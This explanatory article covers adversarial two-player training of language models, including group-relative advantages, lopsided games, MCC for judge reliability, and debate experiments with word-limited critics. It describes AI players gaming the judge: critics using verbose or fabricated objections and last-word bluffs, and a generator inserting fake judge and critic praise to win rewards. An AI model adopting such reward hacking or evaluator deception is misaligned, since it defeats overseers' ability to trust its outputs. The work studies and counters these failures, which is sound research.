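# Balancing adversarial training between AI players: how constraints stop one side from dominating or exploiting the judge

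## How two-player training works and what it means for one side to dominate

Adversarial training between AI players is a family of machine-learning methods in which two models learn by competing, and each earns a reward that depends on the outcome. One model may write solutions to mathematics problems while the other looks for mistakes in them, or one may try to provoke harmful answers from the other, which learns to refuse. The players supply each other with practice material, so developers need fewer human-written examples, and the difficulty rises as the players improve. But one player can begin to win nearly every game, often by exploiting mistakes in how the result is judged, and the other then stops learning. Developers try to prevent this by restricting what a player may do, see or gain.

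In self-play, a model trains against itself, its copies or its earlier versions. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the method from the backgammon program TD-Gammon through AlphaGo to OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and applies it to language models. A single model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game, and a prompt specifies which side it is on. After this training, one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged 44.5% on eight reasoning benchmarks, up from 34.0%, although the games contained no benchmark problems.

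### Rewards, adjudicators and updates

Most of these games are constant-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. If one player receives a reward of r, the other receives 1 − r. Zero-sum games use rewards of +1 and −1 instead, but this does not affect which strategies are best. The adjudicator is whatever turns a played game into those rewards. It can be a rule (as in tic-tac-toe), a physics simulator, a trained classifier, or a judge, which is a language model that reads what the players wrote.

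Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the reward on a check against a known answer, while reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) bases it on another model's verdict. According to *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), most self-play with language models has stayed in mathematics and code, where automatic checkers give reliable rewards. RLAIF can be used for tasks that have no such checker, but a model's verdicts contain systematic errors, and training rewards a player for exploiting them.

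Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a game of this type in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A generator writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and a critic argues against it. A weaker judge, whose weights never change, then votes eight times on whether the generator wins. If six votes go to the generator, the generator receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

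The training algorithm then uses the rewards to update the model. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model produces a group of G responses to the same prompt, the adjudicator scores each one, and the algorithm computes each response's group-relative advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, and six of eight responses win, the mean is 0.75, so each winner has an advantage of 0.25 and each loser −0.75. Many versions also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

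In a game with several turns, the group must consist of alternative replies at the same point in play. Kenton and colleagues pick a turn at random, play the game once up to that turn, sample several replies there, and continue the game from each reply to a verdict.

GRPO in its original form also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. The algorithm multiplies the penalty by a coefficient and subtracts it directly from the objective it maximizes, rather than from the rewards. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from where it began. In a two-player game, the penalty probably mildly restrains both sides, since it is larger for an exploit that looks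 nothing like the reference model's ordinary text.

### Why lopsided games teach little

If all the responses in a group receive the same reward, every reward equals the group mean, so every group-relative advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives G = 8 as a typical group size. If a player wins with probability p and the games are independent, the chance that all eight results are the same is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training robot policies, uses the same expression to calculate the expected number of responses needed for one informative group, which is G / (1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ).

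| Chance of winning, p | Chance that all 8 results agree | Responses per informative group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 0.95 | 66% | 24 |
| 0.99 | 92% | 104 |

These percentages are minimums because they assume the same p on every prompt. A player could also average 95% by always winning on 19 out of 20 prompts and always losing on the other, and then no group would provide a learning signal.

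When the losing player has a 1% chance of winning, 92% of its groups consist of eight losses, so the player that most needs to change also gets almost no indication of how. Its rare wins don't quite make up for this, because Yang and colleagues prove that the group-relative advantage always understates the true one when the chance of winning, p, is below 1/G, where G is the group size. A lone win in a group of eight has an advantage of 0.875, but the correct figure at p = 0.01 is 0.99.

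Silent groups, in which every response gets the same reward, are common even with a single player. *Selective Rollout* (2026) trained an agent on household tasks in a text environment and found that 42% of groups were silent on average, with the share varying between 10% and 90% from one iteration to the next. *DAPO* reports that the number of prompts the model always answered correctly kept growing during training. Its solution was to sample extra prompts and discard those whose groups were all correct or all wrong. Adding this filter to the system's other changes raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. Such a filter works when plenty of other problems are available. In a two-player game, much of the difficulty comes from the opponent, and once one side wins on almost every problem, a developer who filters has to generate about a hundred responses to get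 one useful group.

If training includes a KL penalty, the model can keep changing even when the judge's verdicts provide no learning signal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems on which a model's 512 attempts had either all succeeded or all failed. During training on these problems, the KL term dominated the updates. In a lopsided game, such a penalty would therefore tend to pull both players back towards the reference model.

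Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, observed the loss of signal in actual two-player training, on games of bargaining and verbal trickery. They track match entropy, a measure of how varied the results are:

H = −(1 / log 3) × Σ pₒ log pₒ

The sum runs over wins, draws and losses. H is 1 when the three are equally common and 0 when every game ends the same way. H soon fell to near zero in ordinary self-play. In a negotiation game, the training reward and game length looked normal throughout, but the model's win rate against a fixed outside opponent, Gemini 2.0, declined.

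Their remedy keeps a fast and a slow running average of each role's results. When the two averages agree and match entropy is low, the algorithm reduces the credit for the common outcome and increases it for the rare one. The small Qwen model trained this way won an average of 32% of negotiations against three outside models, compared with 21% when trained with the best competing method. However, the method reacts to lopsided scores even when they are deserved.

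Fractional rewards make it less likely that all responses in a group tie and yield no update. Suppose that each of the judge's votes favours a player with probability 0.95, independently of the others. If eight responses get eight votes each, all 64 votes agree only 3.8% of the time, compared with 66% for all eight votes when each response gets one. With a probability of 0.99, the figures are 53% and 92%. *Prism-GRPO* goes further by using a continuous quality score, so exact ties have probability zero and every group yields an update.

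A player does not necessarily learn anything useful from an update, though. If the eight responses are equally persuasive, the differences between their tallies are due to chance. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies these differences, because a group in which one response lost a single vote gets the same advantages as a group in which that response lost all eight.

### Unequal games, better players and fooled adjudicators

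A lopsided score can have several causes, which call for different responses. One is that the game itself may be unequal. A game's fair value is the share of wins each side should get if both play equally well and the adjudicator makes no mistakes. Liu and colleagues point out that the first mover has an advantage in tic-tac-toe and that the two sides in their poker game have different information. Debate over solutions is unequal in another way, because a generator that is right 70% of the time wins 70% of its games if the judge never errs, and its share should rise as it gets better at mathematics. A developer who forced this game to 50/50 would be making the judge err.

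An unequal game needs a separate baseline for each role. SPIRAL subtracts the role's running average in that game from each result, so a player earns credit only for doing better than its role usually does. When Liu and colleagues removed these baselines, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning. The text shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and the average benchmark score fell from 44% to 40%. But if one role always wins, its average becomes a win, so the difference is zero and the training signal disappears, as it does in a group whose results are all the same.

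One player dominates when it wins nearly every game, however well the other plays. A player can reach this point through skill. When a strong chess program beats a beginner every time, the rules still identify the winner correctly. The only problem is that the beginner loses with better and worse moves alike, and so can't learn from the results which were better. An easier opponent, or a pause in the stronger player's training, may be enough to make the results useful again.

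A player can also dominate through adjudicator exploitation, which means winning through the adjudicator's systematic errors without doing the task better. When the adjudicator is a judge, this is usually called judge hacking. For example, a critic may win because the judge favours long critiques, as happened to Kenton and colleagues before they imposed a word limit. More practice then does little to help the loser, because the quality of its work no longer decides the game. Practice may even do harm, since a generator that loses with correct answers can recover fastest by finding an exploit of its own.

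Balanced results are weaker evidence of healthy training than they look, because a model that plays a near-copy of itself will win about half its games almost automatically. In SPIRAL, the model won 52.3%, 51.7% and 50.9% of its games against recent versions of itself at three stages of training. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of a steady challenge, and they contrast it with training against a fixed Gemini model, where the win rate climbed from 0% to 62.5% and learning levelled off. The contrast is informative, but the improvement on outside benchmarks is better evidence of learning than either the balanced win rates or the average reward, since the two players' rewards in a constant-sum game always average 0.5.

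A judge adds to the difficulty because both players may be exploiting it at once. If the generator and the critic both bluff, the verdicts can split evenly for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. The players may also cycle through strategies, each adapting to the other's latest trick. Kenton and colleagues therefore do not rely on a stable win rate, and also play each version of one player against earlier and later versions of the other. This cross-play shows whether a player is still getting better at winning, but not whether its wins are deserved, because the same judge decides those games.

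### Measuring whether the adjudicator still works

To find that out, a developer needs some games for which the right verdict is known. Treat the judge as a classifier that accepts or rejects the generator's answers, and count four outcomes: right answers accepted (true positives, TP), right answers rejected (false negatives, FN), wrong answers accepted (false positives, FP) and wrong answers rejected (true negatives, TN). The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines them:

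MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It ranges from −1 (every verdict is wrong) through 0 (the verdicts are no better than chance) to 1 (every verdict is right). For example, three invented judges each rule on 100 answers, 70 of them correct.

| Judge | TP | FN | FP | TN | Generator wins | Verdicts correct | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60 | 10 | 8 | 22 | 68% | 82% | 0.58 |
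| Captured by the critic | 14 | 56 | 1 | 29 | 15% | 43% | 0.21 |
| Captured by the generator | 69 | 1 | 27 | 3 | 96% | 72% | 0.20 |

The bottom row shows why accuracy, the plain share of correct verdicts, is a poor warning sign. This judge accepts 27 of the 30 wrong answers and still rules correctly 72% of the time, because most answers happen to be right. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, argue that accuracy and the F1 score, a popular alternative that ignores true negatives, can be misleadingly high on unbalanced data, whereas MCC is high only if the classifier does well in all four categories. F1 here is 0.87 for the sound judge and 0.83 for the one the generator has captured, so it hardly separates them. MCC also detects false balance. A judge that accepts 50 of the 100 answers at random will on average accept 35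 right ones and 15 wrong ones, which gives a win rate of 50% but an MCC of zero.

MCC has its own defects. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) notes that it depends on prevalence, here the share of answers that are correct. This matters for training because that share changes as the generator learns. If the sound judge kept the same error rates while the generator improved from 70 to 90 correct answers in 100, the judge's MCC would drop from 0.58 to 0.44 even though neither player had exploited it. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) criticises MCC for favouring the classifier with more one-sided decisions when two classifiers' errors are equally serious on the paper's preferred measure. MCC also does not show which player is at fault, since the two captured judges score almost the same. It makes sense to track the two error rates alongside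 it, because a critic that exploits the judge makes it reject right answers more often, and a generator that does so makes it accept wrong ones more often.

### Player constraints

A player constraint is a limit that developers place on a player in training. It can apply to the player's actions or output (the force of a robot's push, the length of a critique), its information (which parts of the game it sees), its capacity (the size of the model), its learning speed (how often or how strongly its weights change), its reward (a penalty for certain ways of winning) or the opponents it faces (older or weaker versions as well as the latest one). A constraint is asymmetric if it applies to only one side or limits one side more than the other.

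## A critic held to a word limit before a weaker judge

A word limit is one of the simplest constraints on a player, and the debate training of Kenton and colleagues failed without one. Their August 2026 study compares a generator that trains alone before a judge with one that also faces a critic. The problems come from competition mathematics, so the researchers could use the known answers to measure how often the judge was wrong. The debate training did not use those answers, because it is meant for tasks where nobody has them.

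### The players and the judge

A single model plays both sides, with a different prompt for each. It belongs to the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). The prompts call the generator Alice and the critic Bob. Each player first reasons in a section that neither its opponent nor the judge can see, then writes a visible response.

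The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller, publicly available model. When Kenton and colleagues had it solve the problems itself, it got 66.7% of the validation set right. The player model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers chose this mismatch to imitate a likely future in which developers use one generation of models to supervise the training of the next.

The experiment has three versions of the game, named after the order of turns. In A, the generator writes a solution and the judge reads only that, which is ordinary RLAIF. AB adds a critique, and ABA also gives the generator a rebuttal, which earns the same reward as its solution. In each version, the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer in the original solution is correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The judge's prompt includes an instruction to ignore persuasive language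 and, in AB and ABA, a warning that the critic has instructions to find flaws even in correct solutions. A comparison run with RLVR replaces the judge with an answer checker, which shows roughly how well the model could do if the judge made no mistakes.

### How the critic took over

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost all prompts. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to verbosity bias, the judge's tendency to find longer text more convincing. In a companion post, they add that the generator's accuracy collapsed.

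Many of the critic's wins were undeserved, at least at first. The generator began with slightly under 66% of its answers correct, so a judge that made no errors would have given the critic a little over a third of the games. If a critic wins 95 of 100 games when 65 of the answers are correct, the judge must have rejected at least 60 correct answers. Once the generator's accuracy has collapsed, more of the critic's wins are deserved, and the win rate alone is no longer enough to detect the exploit.

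The lopsided verdicts would explain why the generator stopped improving, but not why it got worse. Kenton and colleagues don't explain the decline in detail. The few votes the generator still won may have depended on something other than correctness, so the updates rewarded the wrong features. The roles may also have interfered with each other, which the researchers list as a general risk of their design. The two players share one set of weights, so updates that teach the critic to write long attacks also change the model that solves the problems.

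The evidence for the takeover is thin. None of the paper's ten figures plots the runs without a word limit, and the text leaves out how many there were, how long the critiques became and how far accuracy fell. The direction of the effect is still credible. Kenton and colleagues note that in another group's concurrent debate training, the critic also exploited the judge, using spurious critiques.

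Kenton and colleagues repeated some of the training on a random fifth of the problems, and the results suggest why an exploit can spread to nearly every prompt. With the answer checker, the reward on training problems rose faster than it had with the full set, but the reward on validation problems ended up lower, as one would expect if the model had overfitted. With the judge and no critic, the gap between training and validation reward widened only a little. What the model had learned about convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than its mathematical skills did. The researchers' intuition is that a judge's errors may be similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each question. They warn that a small number of exploitable prompts could therefore have an outsized effect. If so, removing the prompts on which a critic misbehaved would probably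 help little, because the critic could learn the same trick from the rest.

Kenton and colleagues also point to the order of play. The critic sees the finished solution and can tailor its objections to it, while the generator has to write a solution that will hold up against any objection. They think this is partly how debate is meant to work, since it forces the generator to be overwhelmingly convincing. The advantage lets the critic dominate only if the judge can be misled, because a judge that made no errors would dismiss bad objections however well tailored they were.

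A longer critique may make it easier to mislead the judge, even if the judge doesn't prefer long text. Suppose each spurious objection to a correct solution has a 10% chance of convincing the judge. If a critique contains ten of them and their effects are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. In AB, the generator cannot answer any of them.

### The word limit and the other restraints

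Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals. The prompt states the limit, and a player that exceeds it pays a penalty proportional to the excess. The critic's reward then has this form:

critic's reward = (1 − r) − λ × max(0, w − L)

Here r is the generator's share of the votes, w is the number of words in the critique, L is the word limit and λ is the penalty per extra word. The paper does not give a value for λ. If it were 0.005, a critique 50 words over the limit would lose 0.25, equal to two of the eight votes. Going over the limit would then lower the critic's score unless it won at least one more vote for every 25 extra words.

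The penalty may also let the critic keep learning when every critique it samples wins all eight votes. Critiques over the word limit still earn less, so an algorithm that compares rewards among the sampled critiques would shift the critic towards shorter text. The training algorithm is proprietary, but it samples several responses at the same point in the game, so it probably compares rewards this way.

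The word limit applies only to the critic's report, not to the generator's solution or to either player's hidden reasoning. The critic can use thousands of words to search for a mistake, but must be brief when reporting it. Under the default prompt, the critic is also supposed to report a single error that changes the outcome and stop after describing it.

Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player game stable. They used the sampling scheme described earlier, which they call prefix-then-diverge. It matters particularly for the critic, whose chances of success depend heavily on whether the solution is wrong. Comparing several critiques of one solution lets the algorithm reward the better critique rather than the one with the easier target. In AB, about half of each batch trains the generator's turn and half trains the critic's.

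### Accuracy and the reliability of the judge

With these restraints in place, debate training reached a higher peak accuracy on the validation problems than training with the judge alone.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only (A) | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate (AB) | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer checker (RLVR) | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The gain of about 2 points is 45% of the gap between the judge-only baseline and RLVR. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's MCC declined steadily. In debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. This matters because developers without known answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training.

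The critic helped to prevent a behaviour that the generator developed in the baseline, where there was no critic. The generator began to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

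In one published example, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in numerical order. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and has finished letter 8 by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The generator assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 may arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary may already have typed it. The generator's solution also contained imaginary remarks by a critic who could find no flaws and a judge who praised the logic, along with the words "To be REWARDED," and the real judge accepted it.

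In debate, the late-stage generator did not impersonate anyone, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge kept working through the solutions step by step.

The statistics overstate how certain the gain in peak accuracy is. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Such attempts tend to succeed or fail together, because some problems are much harder than others, so the effective sample is smaller than the calculation assumes. They acknowledge this. They also used the same validation data to find each run's peak and to measure it, which tends to inflate the figures, though it should do so for both methods.

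Three of the four debate runs each used a different word limit, and the fourth used a different prompt for the critic. Kenton and colleagues pooled the runs after checking that their training dynamics and peak accuracy were similar, and published no separate curves for the three limits. The results therefore support a limit between 50 and 150 words but don't show which is best. They tested no limit above 150 words, so the critic could start to dominate at 200 words or only at 2,000.

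The lower learning rate makes it harder to tell what kept the judge reliable. If debate had simply slowed everything down by a factor of four, the impersonation that was nearly universal 30% of the way through the baseline would have reached that level at 120% of the run, after training had ended. The paper reports no judge-only run at the reduced rate. Slower learning is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the debate runs gained accuracy and then held it for more than half of training. In a separate experiment, debate training also lost reliability faster with a weakened judge than with the standard one. But the word limit, the critic and the learning rate changed together, so the published results do not separate their effects.

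### Matching players from different stages of training

The rewards in debate levelled off, so Kenton and colleagues used cross-play to find out whether the players had stopped learning or were improving at the same rate. In debate with a 100-word limit, they matched each player against opponents from 5% earlier and 5% later in the training run.

Later versions of the generator won more often against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later versions of the critic won more often against a fixed generator until roughly 25%. Neither player improved consistently after that. The players did not appear to be cycling through strategies, and the generator's validation accuracy also levelled off at around 40%.

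So late in training, the two players were probably at a real standstill, rather than both improving at the same pace. But the test paired opponents from nearby stages, so it could miss a slow cycle, such as one in which a late critic loses to a much earlier generator. The cross-play results also don't explain why the critic stopped improving so soon. It might have found the best critiques that fit within 100 words, or reached the limit of what this judge would accept.

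### What the critic still did within the limit

The limited critic developed two main strategies. One was to point out steps the generator had skipped or claims it had not justified, which often convinced the judge. The other was to complain about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. These complaints sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

A published example of the first strategy comes from a run with a 100-word limit. The generator had to minimise the product of two sums that add up to 8. It reduced this to finding the smallest possible value of one sum, which it took from a condition on the derivative of a cubic equation. The critic replied, in about 70 words, that the cubic has only one real root at that value, whereas the problem requires three positive ones. The critic was right, and the judge ruled against the generator. The generator's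 answer of about 15.86 was close to the true minimum of about 15.97, so the mistake would have been easy to miss.

In another example, the generator had correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence. The critic claimed that the solution was inconsistent about a first term of zero. The judge went through the algebra and rejected the objection. The word limit had not stopped the critic from bluffing, but the judge was able to check this short bluff.

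The default prompt calls the critic an "Honest Broker", instructs it to confirm correct solutions and describes misleading the judge as a failure in its role. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way as a critic prompted to make the strongest possible case against the solution. The rewards explain this change. If the critic confirms a correct solution, the judge will probably give the generator all eight votes, and the critic receives nothing. An objection that wins even one vote earns the critic 0.125.

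Kenton and colleagues found the same thing when they told the generator to give convincing but incorrect answers. At first it followed the instruction, sometimes so clumsily that it wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training it learned to ignore the instruction, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as a generator with the normal prompt.

A critic instructed to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge kept believing them. Reward seems to have overridden the prompts only where following them lost games. Inventing errors in correct solutions won games, so training did not discourage it.

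Under a 150-word limit, the critic still relied on style. Its critiques became more aggressive, with bold text and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated the game, although the generator's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues describe critiques in capital letters that demanded a verdict against the generator because of some catastrophic flaw, which they consider judge hacking. This suggests that a length limit may simply shift the pressure to other biases. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a later paper on debate, credits their study with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking relative to RLAIF, but still calls judge exploitation an open challenge.

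### A weaker judge and the right of reply

Kenton and colleagues then deliberately weakened the judge. They switched off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve a problem alone and had to rely on what the players wrote.

The judge-only generator exploited the weakened judge very quickly. Debate with a single critique did better, but the critic relied mainly on what the researchers call "audacious bluffs". It made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Most of its valid objections concerned copying mistakes. A word limit does little to prevent fabricated quotations, because they can be very short. The standard judge could catch some false claims by working through the solution, but the weakened one was easily swayed.

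The judge's MCC was most stable with a rebuttal (ABA), less stable in AB and least stable in A, and validation accuracy followed the same order. ABA training under the weakened judge nearly matched the accuracy of AB training under the standard judge. MCC declined at a similar rate in those two cases, though it started lower with the weakened judge. The researchers suggest that accuracy may depend more on how fast the judge deteriorates than on how good it is initially.

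In one ABA game, the generator correctly solved a problem about two numbers with xʸ = yˣ. The critic told the judge to look carefully at a derivative in the solution, without naming an error. The generator replied that the derivative was standard and the analysis of its sign was correct, and the judge accepted the answer. During training, the generator also began using bold text, capital letters and accusations against the critic in some rebuttals. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it did in AB.

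The rebuttal may have worked in two ways. It gives the judge information, since the generator can point out false quotations. It also takes the last word away from the critic, which reduces the advantage of going second without shortening the critique. The two effects are hard to separate because the published curves show MCC but not how often the judge rejected right answers or accepted wrong ones. If turn order mattered more, the judge should reject fewer right answers and perhaps accept more wrong ones.

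In preliminary experiments with the standard judge, Kenton and colleagues saw no advantage for ABA, which adds a rebuttal, over AB. They attribute this to the judge already being robust after a single critique. A rebuttal lengthens every game and splits the training across three turns, so it makes most sense when the judge is too weak to check the critic's claims.

### Variants that did not help

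Several other changes to the game or the reward failed to reduce exploitation. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues tried letting the judge declare a draw and, separately, using a critic that did not learn. Both versions did about as well as the judge-only baseline or worse. The researchers conclude that the critic has to train alongside the generator. This fits the result with fixed critics, since a generator can learn to get past a critic that never changes, just as it can with a fixed judge. So a developer can't balance the game just by permanently freezing the stronger player.

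The researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one, hoping that a correct solution would make the faults in an incorrect one easier to see. The generator exploited this judge faster than the usual one, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. A comparison always produces a winner, so if both solutions are wrong, the more persuasive one still earns the full reward. This experiment was also preliminary, with a matched baseline but no separate validation set.

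The failure most relevant to player constraints came from a limit on the generator. In judge-only training, Kenton and colleagues asked the generator to write its solution as numbered steps, with a character limit on each step and a penalty for breaking the format. Short steps should have been easier to check, but accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and later fell faster. The researchers speculate that following the format took capacity away from the mathematics. This format restricted how the generator wrote the solution itself, whereas the critic's word limit restricts only how it reports an error.

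### Teaching a critic to defend the truth

One possible reason the critic stalled early was that it couldn't recognise wrong answers. To test this, Kenton and colleagues held the generator fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the known answers. In one experiment, the critic classified solutions as right or wrong and earned a reward for being correct. It learned to do this reasonably well, even on new problems, so it was able to recognise wrong answers.

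In the other experiment, the critic earned its reward when the judge reached the true verdict, so it had to support the generator when the generator was right and refute it when it was wrong. Progress was slow. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may change its first assessment too rarely.

The paper notes that the two reward curves are not directly comparable because the tasks differ. Still, the contrast suggests that persuading the judge is harder than finding the error. It also helps explain why a critic might bluff. If accurate objections often fail to persuade the judge, a critic rewarded by votes has less reason to look for them, and a word limit does not make them more persuasive.

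### What a word limit may cost

Debate training has practical drawbacks with or without a word limit. It takes more steps to reach peak accuracy and complicates the software. Separate weights for the two players would stop them from interfering with each other, but would double the memory needed.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the word limit can shut out a valid critique, because the critic may not have room to explain a subtle error in enough depth or with enough nuance. In the companion post, they stress that only the generator's first answer is meant for use. Developers discard the critique and any rebuttal after training. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues a case as strongly as possible whatever the truth. On this view, even a critic that lies is acceptable, as long as the generator learns to give correct answers.

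The experiment with the misleading critic somewhat supports this view. The weakened judge performed worse when the critic was told to deceive it, but the generator's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. A generator can apparently keep learning from a somewhat unreliable judge, as long as correct answers still win more often than incorrect ones. But a judge can be too unreliable to learn from. In the runs without a word limit, the critic's exploits destroyed the accuracy of the answers that developers want to keep.

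Discarding the critique also doesn't solve the problem the limit itself creates. If a critic can't explain a subtle error in 150 words, the judge may accept the wrong answer, and the generator then receives a reward for it. That error can end up in the answers people use. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a limited critic might leave the judge unable to catch subtle flaws.

The word limit probably does little harm in competition mathematics. The critic in the minimisation problem needed only about 70 words to identify a subtle mistake. Runs with different limits also had similar peak accuracy, and if lack of space were a serious problem, the 150-word critic should have done clearly better. But a longer limit might have helped with some problems and harmed others by leaving more room for emphasis, and the pooled results would hide this.

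The judge's task in this study may also have made long critiques more useful. The judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. Finding a faulty step therefore doesn't settle the matter, because a flawed derivation can still end in the right number. The judge may need to work out the correct answer itself. A full alternative solution could help it do so, but would rarely fit into 150 words.

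The word limit could be a much greater handicap in other kinds of work. Kenton and colleagues want to use debate for tasks such as open-ended research and supervising coding agents, where a single attempt can run to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). A critic might have to connect a change early in an attempt with a failure much later, and quote enough of both for the judge to check the connection. The researchers have not yet tested debate training on anything that long, and they list less restrictive ways of balancing the game as essential future work.

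## Other debate experiments in which a player exploited the judge

In another debate experiment from 2026, by Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau, the critic had much more room to write, and it did learn to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues cite this work as concurrent with their own. Both groups used the same basic game of solution, critique and verdict, but Wells and colleagues set no special limit on the critic, only a general length cap on every text either player wrote.

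### A critic that condemned every solution

Wells and colleagues took their problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition math problems. Both players were Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A second set of runs also used the Qwen model as the judge. In the two-turn game, the generator writes a solution and the critic responds. The four-turn game adds a rebuttal from the generator and a final statement from the critic.

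The cap was 768 tokens per text, or very roughly 550 words, including the players' private reasoning. It applied equally to both sides and gave the critic several times as much space as the 50 to 150 words in the DeepMind study. Kenton and colleagues think the cap artificially weakened the Qwen model, since the model could already solve most of these problems before training.

With the Llama judge, debate raised the generator's accuracy more than training with the judge alone, but less than training with an answer checker. With the Qwen judge, all the methods gave similar results, probably because that judge's rulings were almost perfect from the start, so a critic could add little.

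After about 50 steps of the four-turn run with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply, mainly because the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

In the transcripts, the critic did this by attacking every solution in harsh, emotive language and repeatedly calling it inadequate, often for not being a complete proof. That complaint applies to almost any solution of a few hundred words, so the generator's length cap may have made it more plausible. Wells and colleagues call these attacks spurious critiques.

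In the four-turn game, the critic also learned to withhold its attack until the generator had no turn left to answer. In its first response it agreed that the solution appeared correct, which gave the generator nothing to rebut, and then it declared the solution incorrect in its final statement.

### Why the generator kept improving

The generator's accuracy rose throughout training, even as the judge rejected more of its correct solutions. Wells and colleagues suggest that a generator still has an incentive to write the best solution it can, even when it will probably lose. Group-relative advantages can preserve this incentive. If the judge becomes harsher towards all eight solutions to a problem, the group's mean reward falls too and the harshness cancels out. The generator learns from whether correct solutions still win more often than incorrect ones.

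The following invented figures assume groups of eight solutions, half of them correct.

| Judge | Correct solutions that win | Incorrect solutions that win | Average advantage of a correct solution | Groups with identical results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exploit | 90% | 30% | +0.300 | 0.5% |
| After the exploit | 20% | 5% | +0.075 | 33% |

The judge's accuracy drops from 80% to about 58%, and its MCC from 0.61 to 0.23. The updates still favour correct solutions, but more weakly, and a third of the groups provide no signal. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, similarly argue in a 2026 post that a judge only has to be informative on average, much as an imperfect reward model can still improve a player in ordinary reinforcement learning.

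Learning would stop if correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem won equally often, and training would make solutions worse if the incorrect ones won more often. A positive MCC across all problems doesn't rule out either outcome, because a judge could get one by accepting most solutions to easy problems and rejecting most solutions to hard ones, even if it couldn't tell which of eight attempts at the same problem were correct.

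Wells and colleagues base their cost estimate on runs of only 100 steps, which may be too short to show a decline in the generator's accuracy. Some of the improvement may also have come from the generator learning to fit its solutions into 768 tokens, which it could do even with a poor judge.

The evidence is preliminary. Each plotted run used a single random seed, and Wells and colleagues spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the judge-only baseline. They also didn't test a critic that never learns, or try removing the note in the prompts that encouraged players to seek the truth. They therefore make no claims about which method is better. The finding that players exploited the judge is better supported, because it appeared with both judges and is visible in the transcripts.

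### No reward for honesty, and the last word

Wells and colleagues blame the game's design. The critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution, and it isn't rewarded for honesty or penalized for a failed bluff. The problem is worse on easy material, where most solutions are correct and an honest critic would lose most of its games.

The other is the last-mover advantage, since the critic speaks last in both versions of the game. A rebuttal is supposed to let the generator expose the critic's false claims, but it can't do that if the critic saves them until afterwards. Extra rounds would not solve this as long as the critic always speaks last.

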